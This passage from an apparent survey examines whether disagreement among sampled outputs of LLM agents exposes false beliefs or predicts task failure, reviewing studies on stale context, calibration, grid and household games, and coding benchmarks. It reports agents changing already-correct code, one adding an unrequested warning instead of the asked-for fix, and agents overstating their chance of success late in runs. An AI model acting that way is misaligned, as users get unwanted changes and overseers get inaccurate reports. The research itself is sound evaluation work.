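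The effect of a bad history also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises those experiments as showing that larger models were no less prone to this effect, but that it disappeared when models reasoned first. However, the reasoning can also mislead the model. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to gpt-oss-20b's unfinished reasoning in the grid game, asserting that its second-choice move was correct, and then forced it to choose. It switched every time if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. These rates would probably be lower if the model could continue reasoning and correct itself.

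### A change that the agent did not see

Some false beliefs arise even when the agent's history contains no mistakes. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent read in a shop's configuration file that orders of at least 100 qualified for free shipping. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without showing the agent the change. When they asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent said no.

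Suppose there is a second copy of the shop in which nobody edits the file. The agent gives the same answer, but this time it is right. No amount of sampling can distinguish the two cases, because the agent has the same history in both.

Let *w* and *w′* be two worlds that have produced the same history *h*. A score computed from the history alone has the form *S* = *f*(*h*, *r*), where *r* stands for the random numbers used in sampling. These numbers have the same distribution in both worlds. So for every value *s*,

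P(*S* ≤ *s* | *w*) = P(*f*(*h*, *r*) ≤ *s*) = P(*S* ≤ *s* | *w′*).

The two scores are equal if they are computed with the same random numbers and differ only by chance if they are computed with fresh ones, so the AUROC for telling one world from the other is exactly 0.5.

The proof does not depend on how *f* works, so it applies to vote share, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, verbalized confidence, a probe on the model's hidden states, and a second model that reads the same history. It also holds regardless of how many samples are drawn.

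The proof still allows an agent to know that a change is likely. Suppose the key moves 30% of the time when another character is in the kitchen, and 2% of the time otherwise. An agent that has seen the other character go in should be less sure that the key is still in the drawer, and a score can reflect this. With 100 histories of each kind, a score that only separated the two kinds would have an AUROC of 0.76 for finding false beliefs. But it would not have detected any of the changes, because it would rank true and false beliefs at random within each kind. A good average result on outdated beliefs may therefore show only that the score separates risky situations from safe ones.

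Elapsed time is one such sign of risk. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that measures the soil moisture of houseplants. A reading from four days ago is no longer reliable because the soil has dried since then. An agent can take elapsed time into account only if its history records when it made each observation.

The environment can change while the agent is thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) notes that an agent operating a computer chooses its action from one view of the screen and applies it to whatever the screen shows when the action arrives. Drawing ten samples one after another lengthens the delay between the view and the action, so a belief can become outdated while the agent is checking it.

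The remedy is for the agent to reopen the file. The two shops then produce different histories, so the proof no longer applies. Software that monitors the file for edits could also raise an alarm, because it uses information missing from the agent's history.

### Evidence that the agent saw and ignored

An agent may also return to the kitchen, read that the drawer is empty, and still say that the key is in it. This looks like the same outdated belief, but the agent's history now differs from the one it would have if the key had never moved, so a score could in principle reflect the difference.

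Researchers have built tests for this kind of failure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes situations in which an agent's last action visibly had no effect, and gives the lowest mark to an agent that carries on as if it had worked. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) records separately whether an agent notes in its reasoning that a scheduled date has passed and whether it still treats the event as upcoming in its final advice. An agent can make the second mistake even after noting that the date has passed.

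Whether sampling exposes such a failure depends on how often a sample uses the evidence. If each sample has a 20% chance of taking the empty drawer into account, ten samples will all miss it about 11% of the time, and otherwise at least one will disagree. Disagreement is less likely if the samples start from a point after the agent has reached its conclusion. Researchers have begun planting false tool results to study how likely agents are to notice conflicting evidence.

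### When disagreement is correct

An agent that has not yet searched the kitchen should be unsure where the key is. If the key is equally likely to be in any of five places, the agent's answers should spread evenly over them, with a semantic entropy of 1.61 nats. This uncertainty is a good reason to search, but the agent doesn't hold a false belief. An agent that answered "drawer" ten times without any evidence would be more worrying, although its entropy would be 0.

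Ordinary evaluation does not show this difference. Any single answer about the unsearched kitchen will be wrong 80% of the time, so a method that flags the question is counted as detecting an error. Finding false beliefs requires comparing the spread of the answers with the agent's evidence.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) makes such a comparison for questions, on the principle that a model should be more uncertain when more information is missing. Where the context resolved more of the model's uncertainty, its answers were more accurate. At one level of context, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 19%. Confidence did worse partly because the model gave confident, consistent but wrong answers to one group of questions. So answers do vary more when there is less evidence, as expected, but the relationship is far too loose for an observer to infer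 from entropy how much evidence an agent has.

Agents can also gather missing information. Oh and colleagues criticise methods that only add up uncertainty from step to step, because looking something up or asking the user should reduce that uncertainty. In the text game, the agent's answers should vary before it opens the drawer and agree afterwards. If they agree equally before and after, the observation has made no visible difference to the belief.

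### When agreement hides doubt

Vote share measures confidence only if the model gives each answer about as often as the probability it assigns to that answer. Suppose the agent's evidence and its internal estimate both give a probability of 0.6 that the key is in the drawer, 0.3 that it is on the shelf and 0.1 that it is on the table. If the agent answers in those proportions, ten samples will split about 6-3-1. If it always reports its best guess, all ten will be "drawer", and the vote will not reveal the 40% chance of error.

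Rewarding a model for each correct answer favors always giving the most likely one. Always answering "drawer" is right 60% of the time, while giving each answer in proportion to its probability is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. In the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. A model that puts all its probability on "drawer" would therefore receive an infinite penalty the other 40% of the time.

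*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* turns this intuition into a theorem. Suppose a model's top answer has a vote share of 70% on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could then reduce its average penalty by shifting some probability away from the top answer on those questions. The theorem states that vote share is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. Training on text should remove these easy improvements, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers in advance. Training on rewards may not remove them, and a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before reasoning through it.

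More than 650 experiments broadly supported these predictions. Base models were again well calibrated when they answered directly, but many models with assistant training were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and a version trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Reasoning could make models underconfident instead. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its vote share was much lower than its accuracy warranted.

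Most agents combine assistant training with reasoning, so they meet neither condition for good calibration. An answer with a vote share of 1.0 may be only a best guess, and an answer with a vote share of 0.5 may be correct. These experiments covered only mathematics and trivia, so they don't show whether vote share more often overstates or understates the reliability of beliefs about an environment.

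Developers can try to fix the problem through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes rewarding a model for a combination of correctness and agreement with its other samples. This changes the distribution of the model's answers, unlike training it to state its confidence more accurately. An observer who can't retrain the agent can ask how likely it is that the key is in the drawer instead of asking where the key is, although the probability it states may also be wrong.

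### What makes two answers the same

Grouping answers by mutual entailment works for short factual answers, but Lin and colleagues explain why it doesn't work for actions. Different database queries can return the same result, and repeating a query can return a new result if the database has changed in between. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent may depend on the agent's goal.

A natural rule counts two state reports as the same if they are true in exactly the same states of the environment. "The red key is in the drawer" then matches "The drawer contains the red key", but "in the kitchen" still does not match "in the kitchen drawer". An observer can avoid such partial overlaps by listing the possible answers in advance and assigning each report to one of them. This assignment always produces an equivalence relation.

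How the list groups answers still affects the score. If four samples give the kitchen drawer, three the kitchen table and three the bedroom shelf, the top answer has a vote share of 0.4 when answers are grouped by exact location and 0.7 when they are grouped by room. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines calibration relative to such a grouping for this reason, and a model may be calibrated under one grouping but not another. Reports about an environment must also specify a time. "The chest is locked" at step 5 and "The chest is open" at step 20 don't conflict if the agent unlocked it at step 12.

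For actions, let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Two actions *a* and *b* are the same in *s* if *T*(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *b*). With a simulator, an observer can save the state, try each action from it and compare the results. Whether two actions are the same depends on the state. For example, "open chest" and "wait" have the same result when the chest is locked, but not when it is unlocked.

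Grouping actions by their results can also merge different beliefs. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. If there are walls above and to the left, "up" and "left" have the same result, but "up" suggests a false belief about the upper wall and "left" suggests one about the left wall. Grouping by exact result can also separate actions that are equally good. Two routes to the kitchen may both be shortest, and an agent that knows this may choose either. Oh and colleagues point out that a high score at one step doesn't show whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several valid options.

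Two beliefs about a rule are the same if they predict the same result for every action in every state. Nobody can check every case in a large environment, so an observer has to compare predictions in a chosen set of situations, much as *Functional Entropy* grouped programs by behaviour. The situations chosen determine which differences the observer can detect. For example, "the red key opens the chest" and "any key opens the chest" agree about the red key but differ about the blue one. An agent that has tried only the red key has seen nothing that separates the two rules, so its samples may reasonably split between them, and the observer would miss that split by testing only the red key.

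### What to sample and what to vary

An observer can ask the agent about a fact directly, but the question can affect the answer. "Is the key in the drawer?" may prompt the model to search its history for something it would not have considered when choosing a move. Sampling the next action avoids this problem but mixes beliefs with goals and planning. If the agent is unsure whether the key is in the kitchen drawer or on the kitchen table, all ten sampled actions may still be "go to the kitchen".

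Repeating whole runs lets the history vary too. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, show what this adds. If *Yₜ* is the agent's decision at step *t* and *Y₍<ₜ₎* stands for its earlier decisions, then

H(*Yₜ*) = H(*Yₜ* | *Y₍<ₜ₎*) + I(*Yₜ*; *Y₍<ₜ₎*).

The left side is the entropy of the decision over all runs. The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, which is what sampling from frozen histories measures. The last term is the mutual information, the part of the entropy that comes from earlier decisions. Suppose the agent writes "drawer" in half of its runs and "shelf" in the other half, and then always follows its note. The decision's entropy is 0 for every frozen history but 0.69 nats over all runs, all of which comes from the earlier choice of what to write.

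Exploring all possible runs is impractical, because branching on ten samples at each step would take more than 100,000 model calls over five steps. Duan and colleagues so continue from only one of the ten samples at each step, which takes 50 calls per run, and estimate the inherited uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differ. Their formula assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what it observes. That assumption fails in a game where "go up" succeeds 75% of the time, because two runs with the same decisions can diverge by luck.

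Repeated runs are better for finding an unreliable step than for checking a belief in the current run. Suppose an agent believes a key is in a drawer, but another character has moved it during the game. A new game may put the key back in the drawer, so the agent could be right about the key in ten new games and still be wrong in the original. Repeating a run can also do harm outside a simulator, where an agent might book the same flight ten times.

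An observer can change the wording, the history or the model, as well as the random draw. The table shows what disagreement can reveal in each case.

| What varies | What disagreement can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Doubt that shows up as different answers | Errors that the model or the history causes in every sample |
| The wording of the question | Answers that depend on phrasing, and contradictions between related answers | A false belief that survives every wording |
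| Parts of the history | Which note or observation a belief depends on | Facts that the agent never observed |
| The model reading the history | Misreadings by one model | False observations that both models accept |
| The whole run | Mistakes that occur in only some runs | Mistakes that occur in every run |

A belief about an environment has many consequences, so a consistency test can ask about those as well as paraphrase the original question. Okcu and colleagues ask both whether the cell to the agent's left is a wall and whether the agent would hit a wall by moving left. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if each is the same in all ten samples.

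Removing part of the history tests what a belief depends on. If the agent stops saying "shelf" after the observer deletes the agent's note, the belief depended on that note, and the observer can compare the note with the original room description. If the agent still says "shelf", the belief has another source. Deleting a true observation can also change the agent's answer, so a change alone does not show that the belief was false.

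A different model may notice a misreading, but Lin and colleagues warn that agreement is weak evidence when agents share a source of information. Two models that read the same false tool result share a source, even if their training was very different.

The number of model calls limits how widely these checks can be used. Checking one fact with ten samples at every step of a 50-step run takes 500 extra calls, and an agent may hold hundreds of beliefs. Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling infeasible for long tasks. An observer could still use it for a few beliefs that an expensive or irreversible action depends on.

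### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier for its three wall collisions, is the most direct evidence here that disagreement over actions is not the same as disagreement over beliefs. The game used one fixed 9 × 9 grid with 39 open cells. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model was carrying the key, but none of its earlier moves, so neither missing evidence nor earlier mistakes in the history can explain the model's inconsistency. The researchers collected 200 runs with gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0.7.

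They measured beliefs by asking the model about the grid and by training probes on its internal activity to decode its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. On 33 states associated with failures, they asked 132 questions of each kind and took the most common of ten answers to each. The most common answer was right 97% of the time about neighbouring walls and 100% of the time about whether the goal or the door was next to the agent. For the key, it was also right 97% of the time, while a single most-likely answer was right only 67% of the time. Voting on belief reports thus worked well even in states where the agent's behaviour had gone wrong.

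The preferred move was much less stable than the reports. As the model reasoned, its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. In a smaller set of 46 decisions, the researchers also repeated six questions about the current state during the reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times in this set, and in only 14 of those changes at least one of the six answers also went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct. An observer who sampled moves partway through the reasoning would have seen disagreement and might have concluded that the model was unsure of its surroundings, though its reports were mostly steady.

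After reasoning, the moves fitted the decoded belief better, but the belief itself looked less certain. Reasoning reduced the average loss from acting against the belief, as reported earlier, while the belief's entropy rose from 1.494 to 2.085. Some of that rise may come from the probes, which identified the exact cell in states they had not seen in training 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after it. But the same pattern appeared in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct both before and after reasoning.

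Reported beliefs instead became slightly more certain. Their average entropy fell from 0.392 to 0.336 bits around the point where the preferred move settled, while their accuracy stayed at about 83%. An agent can therefore appear to gain or lose confidence depending on the measure, although the two comparisons cover different stretches of reasoning.

Beliefs and actions were somewhat related. When the model's preferred move was among the best available, adding the belief reports to other signals helped predict whether the model would abandon that move within the next three sentences. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.273 to 0.334. The study covers one model in a single layout, which the model could see in full. In a game with closed drawers, doubt about the state might cause more of the disagreement over moves. An observer would have to sample both the moves and the belief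 reports to find out.

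## Does disagreement between runs predict that an agent will fail?

Most tests of these methods on agents measure whether disagreement predicts failure at a task, not whether it exposes a false belief. Failure is much easier to record, because a benchmark's software usually checks whether the agent reached the goal. Disagreement between runs predicts failure moderately well, but how well depends heavily on what the researchers compare. It also misses some failures, because agents fail some tasks in the same way every time.

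### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Two runs of the same task soon diverge. In the text game, one agent might start with "look" and then open the drawer, while another opens it immediately. A step-by-step comparison would show a difference at every position, even though both agents opened the drawer when they reached it. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing actions only where the runs were in the same state.

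The description of each moment in a run covers the agent's surroundings and what it has already done or learned. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, the description contains the latest observation, the agent's location, any object it is holding, the available commands and the objects it has moved. In AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps through code, it contains the calls that changed data and the queries the apps answered. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it contains the current page, the product, the selected options and the pages opened so far. Software merges moments with identical descriptions into one node of a graph. Two actions at a node count as the same if their names and arguments match.

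If *n* runs visit node *v*, and *aᵢ*(*v*) is the action that run *i* takes there, the node's consistency is

S(*v*) = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ 1(*aᵢ*(*v*) = *aⱼ*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of runs. This is the share of pairs that chose the same action, the same calculation as Althoubi's collision index but applied to every action instead of only to wrong answers. A node that only one run visits scores 0.

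In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, five of the ten runs chose "look" and five went to countertop 1. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 agreed on "look" and 10 agreed on the countertop, so the consistency, or share of pairs that agreed, was 20/45 = 0.44. At countertop 1 it was 0.80, the value for a 9–1 split. All ten runs then reached countertop 2 and acted identically from there on. All ten succeeded, so the disagreement at the start was only about how to search.

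The score for the whole task weights each node by the number of runs that visited it:

S = Σ *n*(*v*) S(*v*) / (total number of actions in all runs).

The uncertainty is 1 − S. The denominator of S counts every action, but the numerator counts each run only once per node, so going in circles lowers S even when all the runs agree. If ten runs all moved back and forth between the same two states for 50 steps, S would be 20/500 = 0.04, and the uncertainty would be 0.96. High uncertainty therefore helps to detect agents that are stuck, but it doesn't always mean that the runs disagree.

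### Which comparisons predict failure

Ma and colleagues ran three models (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini) ten times on each of 502 tasks at temperature 1. They counted a task as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded. The table gives AUROC values averaged over the three models.

| Method | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
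| Verbalized confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Similarity of arguments | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Similarity of tool order | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 | 0.674 |
| Discrete semantic entropy of whole action sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

Discrete semantic entropy predicted failure no better than chance on AppWorld because it treated each run's complete sequence of actions as one answer. A single extra action puts two runs into different groups, and AppWorld runs averaged between 16 and 28 actions. If two runs had a 90% chance of choosing the same action at each of 20 steps, all 20 actions would match only 12% of the time. When nearly all ten runs are unique, every task has an entropy close to the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether the agent usually succeeds or fails.

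The results also depended on the rule for matching actions. In ALFWorld, 41–60% of the actions were "go to", and the agent's decision was where to go. When Ma and colleagues ignored arguments such as the destination, GPT-5.4 mini's AUROC on ALFWorld fell from 0.907 to 0.807. On AppWorld, where the agents used around 200 different functions, ignoring arguments slightly improved the scores.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), the source of the two similarity measures in the table. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools such as email and calendars. When a model called its tools in much the same order each time, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when the order varied more. The similarity of the tool arguments did not significantly predict success. Two differently worded searches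 may find the same email, but in ALFWorld two different destinations take the agent to different places.

Every method in the table except semantic entropy did worst on WebShop. The rank correlation between GraphACM's consistency and the success rate was only 0.25–0.40 there, compared with 0.80–0.83 on ALFWorld. Some WebShop tasks that failed in all ten runs had high consistency. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reason is WebShop's short, fixed routine of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying. Ten runs can agree on most of these steps and still end with the wrong purchase.

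Some of GraphACM's strong result on ALFWorld may come from recognising long, circular runs, since its score also falls when an agent revisits the same states. Failed tasks there averaged 46–48 actions, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones averaged 15–23. When an agent runs out of steps, its failure is already clear without measuring disagreement. A comparison with run length alone would show how much the disagreement adds. Lin and colleagues made such a comparison for a simple predictor on HotpotQA, where adding the run's final length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

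GraphACM also gives one score per task, so if six of ten runs succeed, those six get the same score as the four that failed.

### Voting and filtering

In question-answering tasks, an observer can compare the runs' final answers as well as their actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models, all now out of date, 200 HotpotQA questions with ten paragraphs to search for each, and ran every model ten times per question. Accuracy was 82–87% when a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% when they followed four or more.

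Some of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions, since a hard question can cause both varied searches and wrong answers. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, using the average accuracy of all four models on each question, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who wants only a warning of failure can ignore this adjustment, because difficulty itself predicts failure. It matters more for judging whether a particular belief is false.

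The best measure for each model detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. These figures are slightly too high if Mehta used the same questions to choose the measures. On 100 of the questions, with five runs each, agreement scored 0.65–0.74 and verbalized confidence 0.48–0.55. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, verbalized confidence had a higher average than every agreement measure except GraphACM. Feedback may explain part of the difference. An ALFWorld agent can observe whether the saltshaker is on the cabinet, while a HotpotQA agent gets no sign that its answer is right. The models and prompts also differed.

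Mehta then compared voting, which takes the most common answer from three runs, with filtering, which gives an answer only if all three agree. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and, in the last column, the percentage of questions answered with filtering.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Filtered answers | Questions answered after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
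| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting added at most two points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action commits the agent to a path that leads to the wrong answer. The runs followed at most two sequences of actions in 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained the most from voting, 4.4 points with ten runs. The choice of questions probably matters too, since PaLM gained much less from voting on HotpotQA than on school mathematics. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent errors were actually correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

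Filtering looks much better in the table because it leaves many questions unanswered. With filtering, Claude correctly answered 0.618 × 0.878 = 54% of all the questions, while majority voting was right on 82%. The majority answer would therefore have been right on about 73% of the questions that the filter left out. Filtering makes sense when a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, or when someone else can handle the remaining questions.

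Comparing only the first few actions saves money, but an early difference between runs is often harmless. In Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.49–0.60. In Yagubyan's data, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared within two steps, and Yagubyan recommends monitoring those steps.

Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in Python projects. The standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 18% of the mean for Claude to 69% for Llama, and the models ranked in the same order as on HotpotQA. This suggests some models are steadier than others across different kinds of work. Mehta had test results for only ten of the 50 tasks, so the experiment does not test whether variation predicts failure on a particular task.

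### Runs that agree and fail

In a second study of coding agents, *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) supplied the missing test results by running four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks and testing every patch they submitted. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of the patches passed. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because someone who checks only whether the agent finished would not notice it.

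Llama 4 Maverick failed in this way on 33 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four. Such tasks accounted for 80% of Llama's failed runs and 68% of GPT-5's. Usually, either all five runs of a task succeeded or none did.

One of the bugs was in the astronomy library Astropy, which silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead decided to keep it and add a warning that the behaviour would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps per run. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and finished in seven steps.

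Mehta concludes that the agents kept rebuilding the same wrong fix. On a scale where 1 is identical, failed patches for the same task had an average similarity in meaning of 0.80–0.91, compared with 0.48–0.57 for patches from different tasks. This comparison favors Mehta's conclusion, because any two patches for the same bug will mention the same files and functions. The overlap in text was only 0.18–0.39. Mehta also counts a failure as silent whenever all five runs submit a patch, even if the patches do different things. The study therefore shows that finishing a task is poor evidence of success, but it does not show how many of these failures would be missed by a method that compares what the patches do.

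Asking the agent to explain its understanding of the bug before editing hardly helped. Claude's success rate fell from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%.

Developers can also train agents to act more consistently across runs. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained a small network to predict from an agent's history how much two future runs would disagree, then rewarded agents for low predicted disagreement. Variation between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and progress on the tasks improved in all eight. The network can estimate consistency from one pass over the history, without new runs. But Abichandani and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistently wrong. If this training makes the remaining errors more uniform, agreement between runs will become weaker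 evidence of success.

### Combining scores from separate steps

An observer can also measure disagreement at each step of a single run and combine the scores. Averaging them can hide high uncertainty at one step. If the entropy is 0.9 nats at one step and 0 at nine others, the average is only 0.09. An average also leaves out the uncertainty that carries over from the agent's earlier choices, which Duan and colleagues designed UProp to include.

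UProp raises its uncertainty estimate for later decisions when the samples at earlier steps differed widely. It then corrects for the number of steps, since long runs would otherwise score high because of their length alone.

On AgentBench-OS, where agents carry out tasks by typing Linux commands, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.738 for semantic entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.574. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, so that uncertainty did help predict failure. Plain entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, scored slightly better than semantic entropy on both benchmarks, with 0.748 on AgentBench-OS and 0.593 on StrategyQA, so the grouping that helped with trivia questions gave no advantage here.

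Multiplying the confidence at each step seems a natural way to estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. The coin-toss example from Lin and colleagues showed earlier that this can fail even when each confidence is calibrated. For two steps with success probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, the probability that both succeed is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two successes. In the coin-toss example, *ρ* is 1. If it were −1, so that exactly one of the two steps always failed, the run would never succeed, although a confidence of 0.5 would still be right for each step.

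Lin and colleagues measured the effect in 512 ALFWorld runs with Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining route to the goal, as computed by ALFWorld's planner. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would complete them without an error, but 62% did. For all 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%. The predictions were too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

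Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can instead overestimate its chance of success. If an agent claims 90% confidence at each of four independent steps but is right only 70% of the time, the product is 0.66 but the real chance of success is 0.24. Lin and colleagues saw this in chains of four questions, where calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 per question grew to 0.36–0.53 for the chain.

They also asked the agent at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. Over the first ten steps in ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts averaged 12 percentage points below the actual success rate. Over the last ten, they averaged 42 points above it. Most runs that last that long fail, and the agent did not lower its forecasts enough to reflect this. Averaging over all the steps can hide the problem, because the early and late errors partly cancel. Qwen's stated confidence in single actions was no better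 at exposing mistakes, averaging 86% for its first wrong action.

### Several agents and long outputs

Some systems have several agents discuss a problem before giving one answer. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty methods on two such systems, Debate and DyLAN. In Debate, agents read each other's replies and revise their own. DyLAN also changes the team during the discussion. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on questions about mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge.

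Semantic entropy, calculated from five final outputs, had an average AUROC of 0.50 with GPT-4o mini and 0.49 with Llama. Long outputs are one likely reason, because two long explanations rarely entail each other in every detail, even if they reach the same answer. Condensing the outputs before comparing them raised the averages only slightly, to 0.54 and 0.56. Deg, which measures how similar outputs are instead of sorting them into groups, reached about 0.6 on the original outputs. Discussion may also remove disagreement before anyone measures it, much as a note in an agent's history does.

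Li and colleagues blame the practice of looking only at the final output. Their repair takes the log-probability of every agent's reply in every round as a measure of its confidence, then averages over the whole discussion. This alone raised the AUROC to 0.71 with GPT-4o mini and 0.70 with Llama. The full method also considers whose replies an agent read before revising its own. It calculates

new confidence = (1 − *w*) × old confidence + *w* × confidence of the revised reply,

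where the weight *w* is larger if the other agents were more confident. Suppose an agent's old confidence is −40, it reads a reply with confidence −20, and its revised reply has confidence −10. The formula gives *w* = 0.62 and a new confidence of about −21, so the agent gets only part of the credit for its more confident reply. This raised the averages to 0.74 and 0.75.

The repair adds almost no computation, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. It also cannot detect a misconception that all the agents hold confidently.

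### The cost of repetition

For a run of 50 steps with one model call per step, the costs are as follows.

| Procedure | Model calls | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 50 | 50 |
| Ten sampled actions at each step of one run | 500 | 50 |
| Ten complete runs | 500 | 500 |
| UProp with ten runs and ten samples per step | 5,000 | 500 |
| Ten sampled actions at three important steps only | 77 | 50 |

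Resampling every step therefore takes as many calls as repeating the whole run. It may still take less computation, because the ten samples at a step share one history, which the provider's software may need to process only once. Complete runs produce ten different histories, so they can share less processing, but they can reveal mistakes that entered a history early.

The price of repeated runs depends on the task. Three runs on a HotpotQA question cost Mehta between 3 and 15 cents. In the coding study, five runs cost about $3 per task with GPT-5 and $16 with Claude.

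Repeating a run is unsafe when its actions have lasting effects. Yagubyan's examples are duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events. Lasting effects also spoil the measurement, because the runs are no longer independent. If the first run moves the red key to the bedroom and nobody resets the game, the second run will correctly report a different location. An observer can avoid both problems by sampling several proposed actions from the same history and carrying out only one. The fifth option in the table does this if its three important steps are the ones the agent cannot undo.

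Oh and colleagues considered all such repetition to take too much computation for long tasks and tested less demanding methods on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent talks to a user and works with a database. They averaged each measure over the run and calculated how well the average predicted the outcome.

| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, verbalized confidence |
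|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these scores are not far above chance, and the last row is based on very few failures. The scores are well below GraphACM's average of 0.811, but the tasks and models were different, so the comparison does not show that repeated runs would have done better on τ²-bench. Repeated runs can be affordable. Ma and colleagues spent about $245 on GPT-5.4 mini, or roughly 50 cents for ten runs of each task. Repeating a task is practical in a simulator before an agent goes into use, but much less so for a live task whose effects nobody can undo.

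### What failure reveals about beliefs

A failed task doesn't show that the agent had a false belief about its environment. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed one SWE-bench task five times because it repeated the same file-reading commands until it reached the 250-step limit. It may have understood everything it read. In the Astropy example, Claude was wrong about what the user wanted, not necessarily about what the code did.

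Disagreement between runs does not show that an agent holds a false belief either. The ten saltshaker runs split evenly between two choices at the first step, and both choices led to success. The quizzes after text games showed that an agent can complete its task while holding many false beliefs that do not affect the outcome.

One experiment in the coding study comes closer to testing a state belief. Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but gave it the original bug report. The belief that the bug was present was therefore false, and the agent could have found this out by running the code. In 50 runs per model on ten tasks, each of the four models changed the correct code in 60–90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting no change in 40%.

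Even these edits do not prove that the agents believed the bug was still there. An agent may have noticed that the code worked and changed it anyway because the instructions seemed to call for a patch. To find out what the agent believed, a researcher would have to stop it before the edit, ask it whether the bug is still present, and check the answer against the code.

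## Does disagreement reveal false beliefs about the current state?

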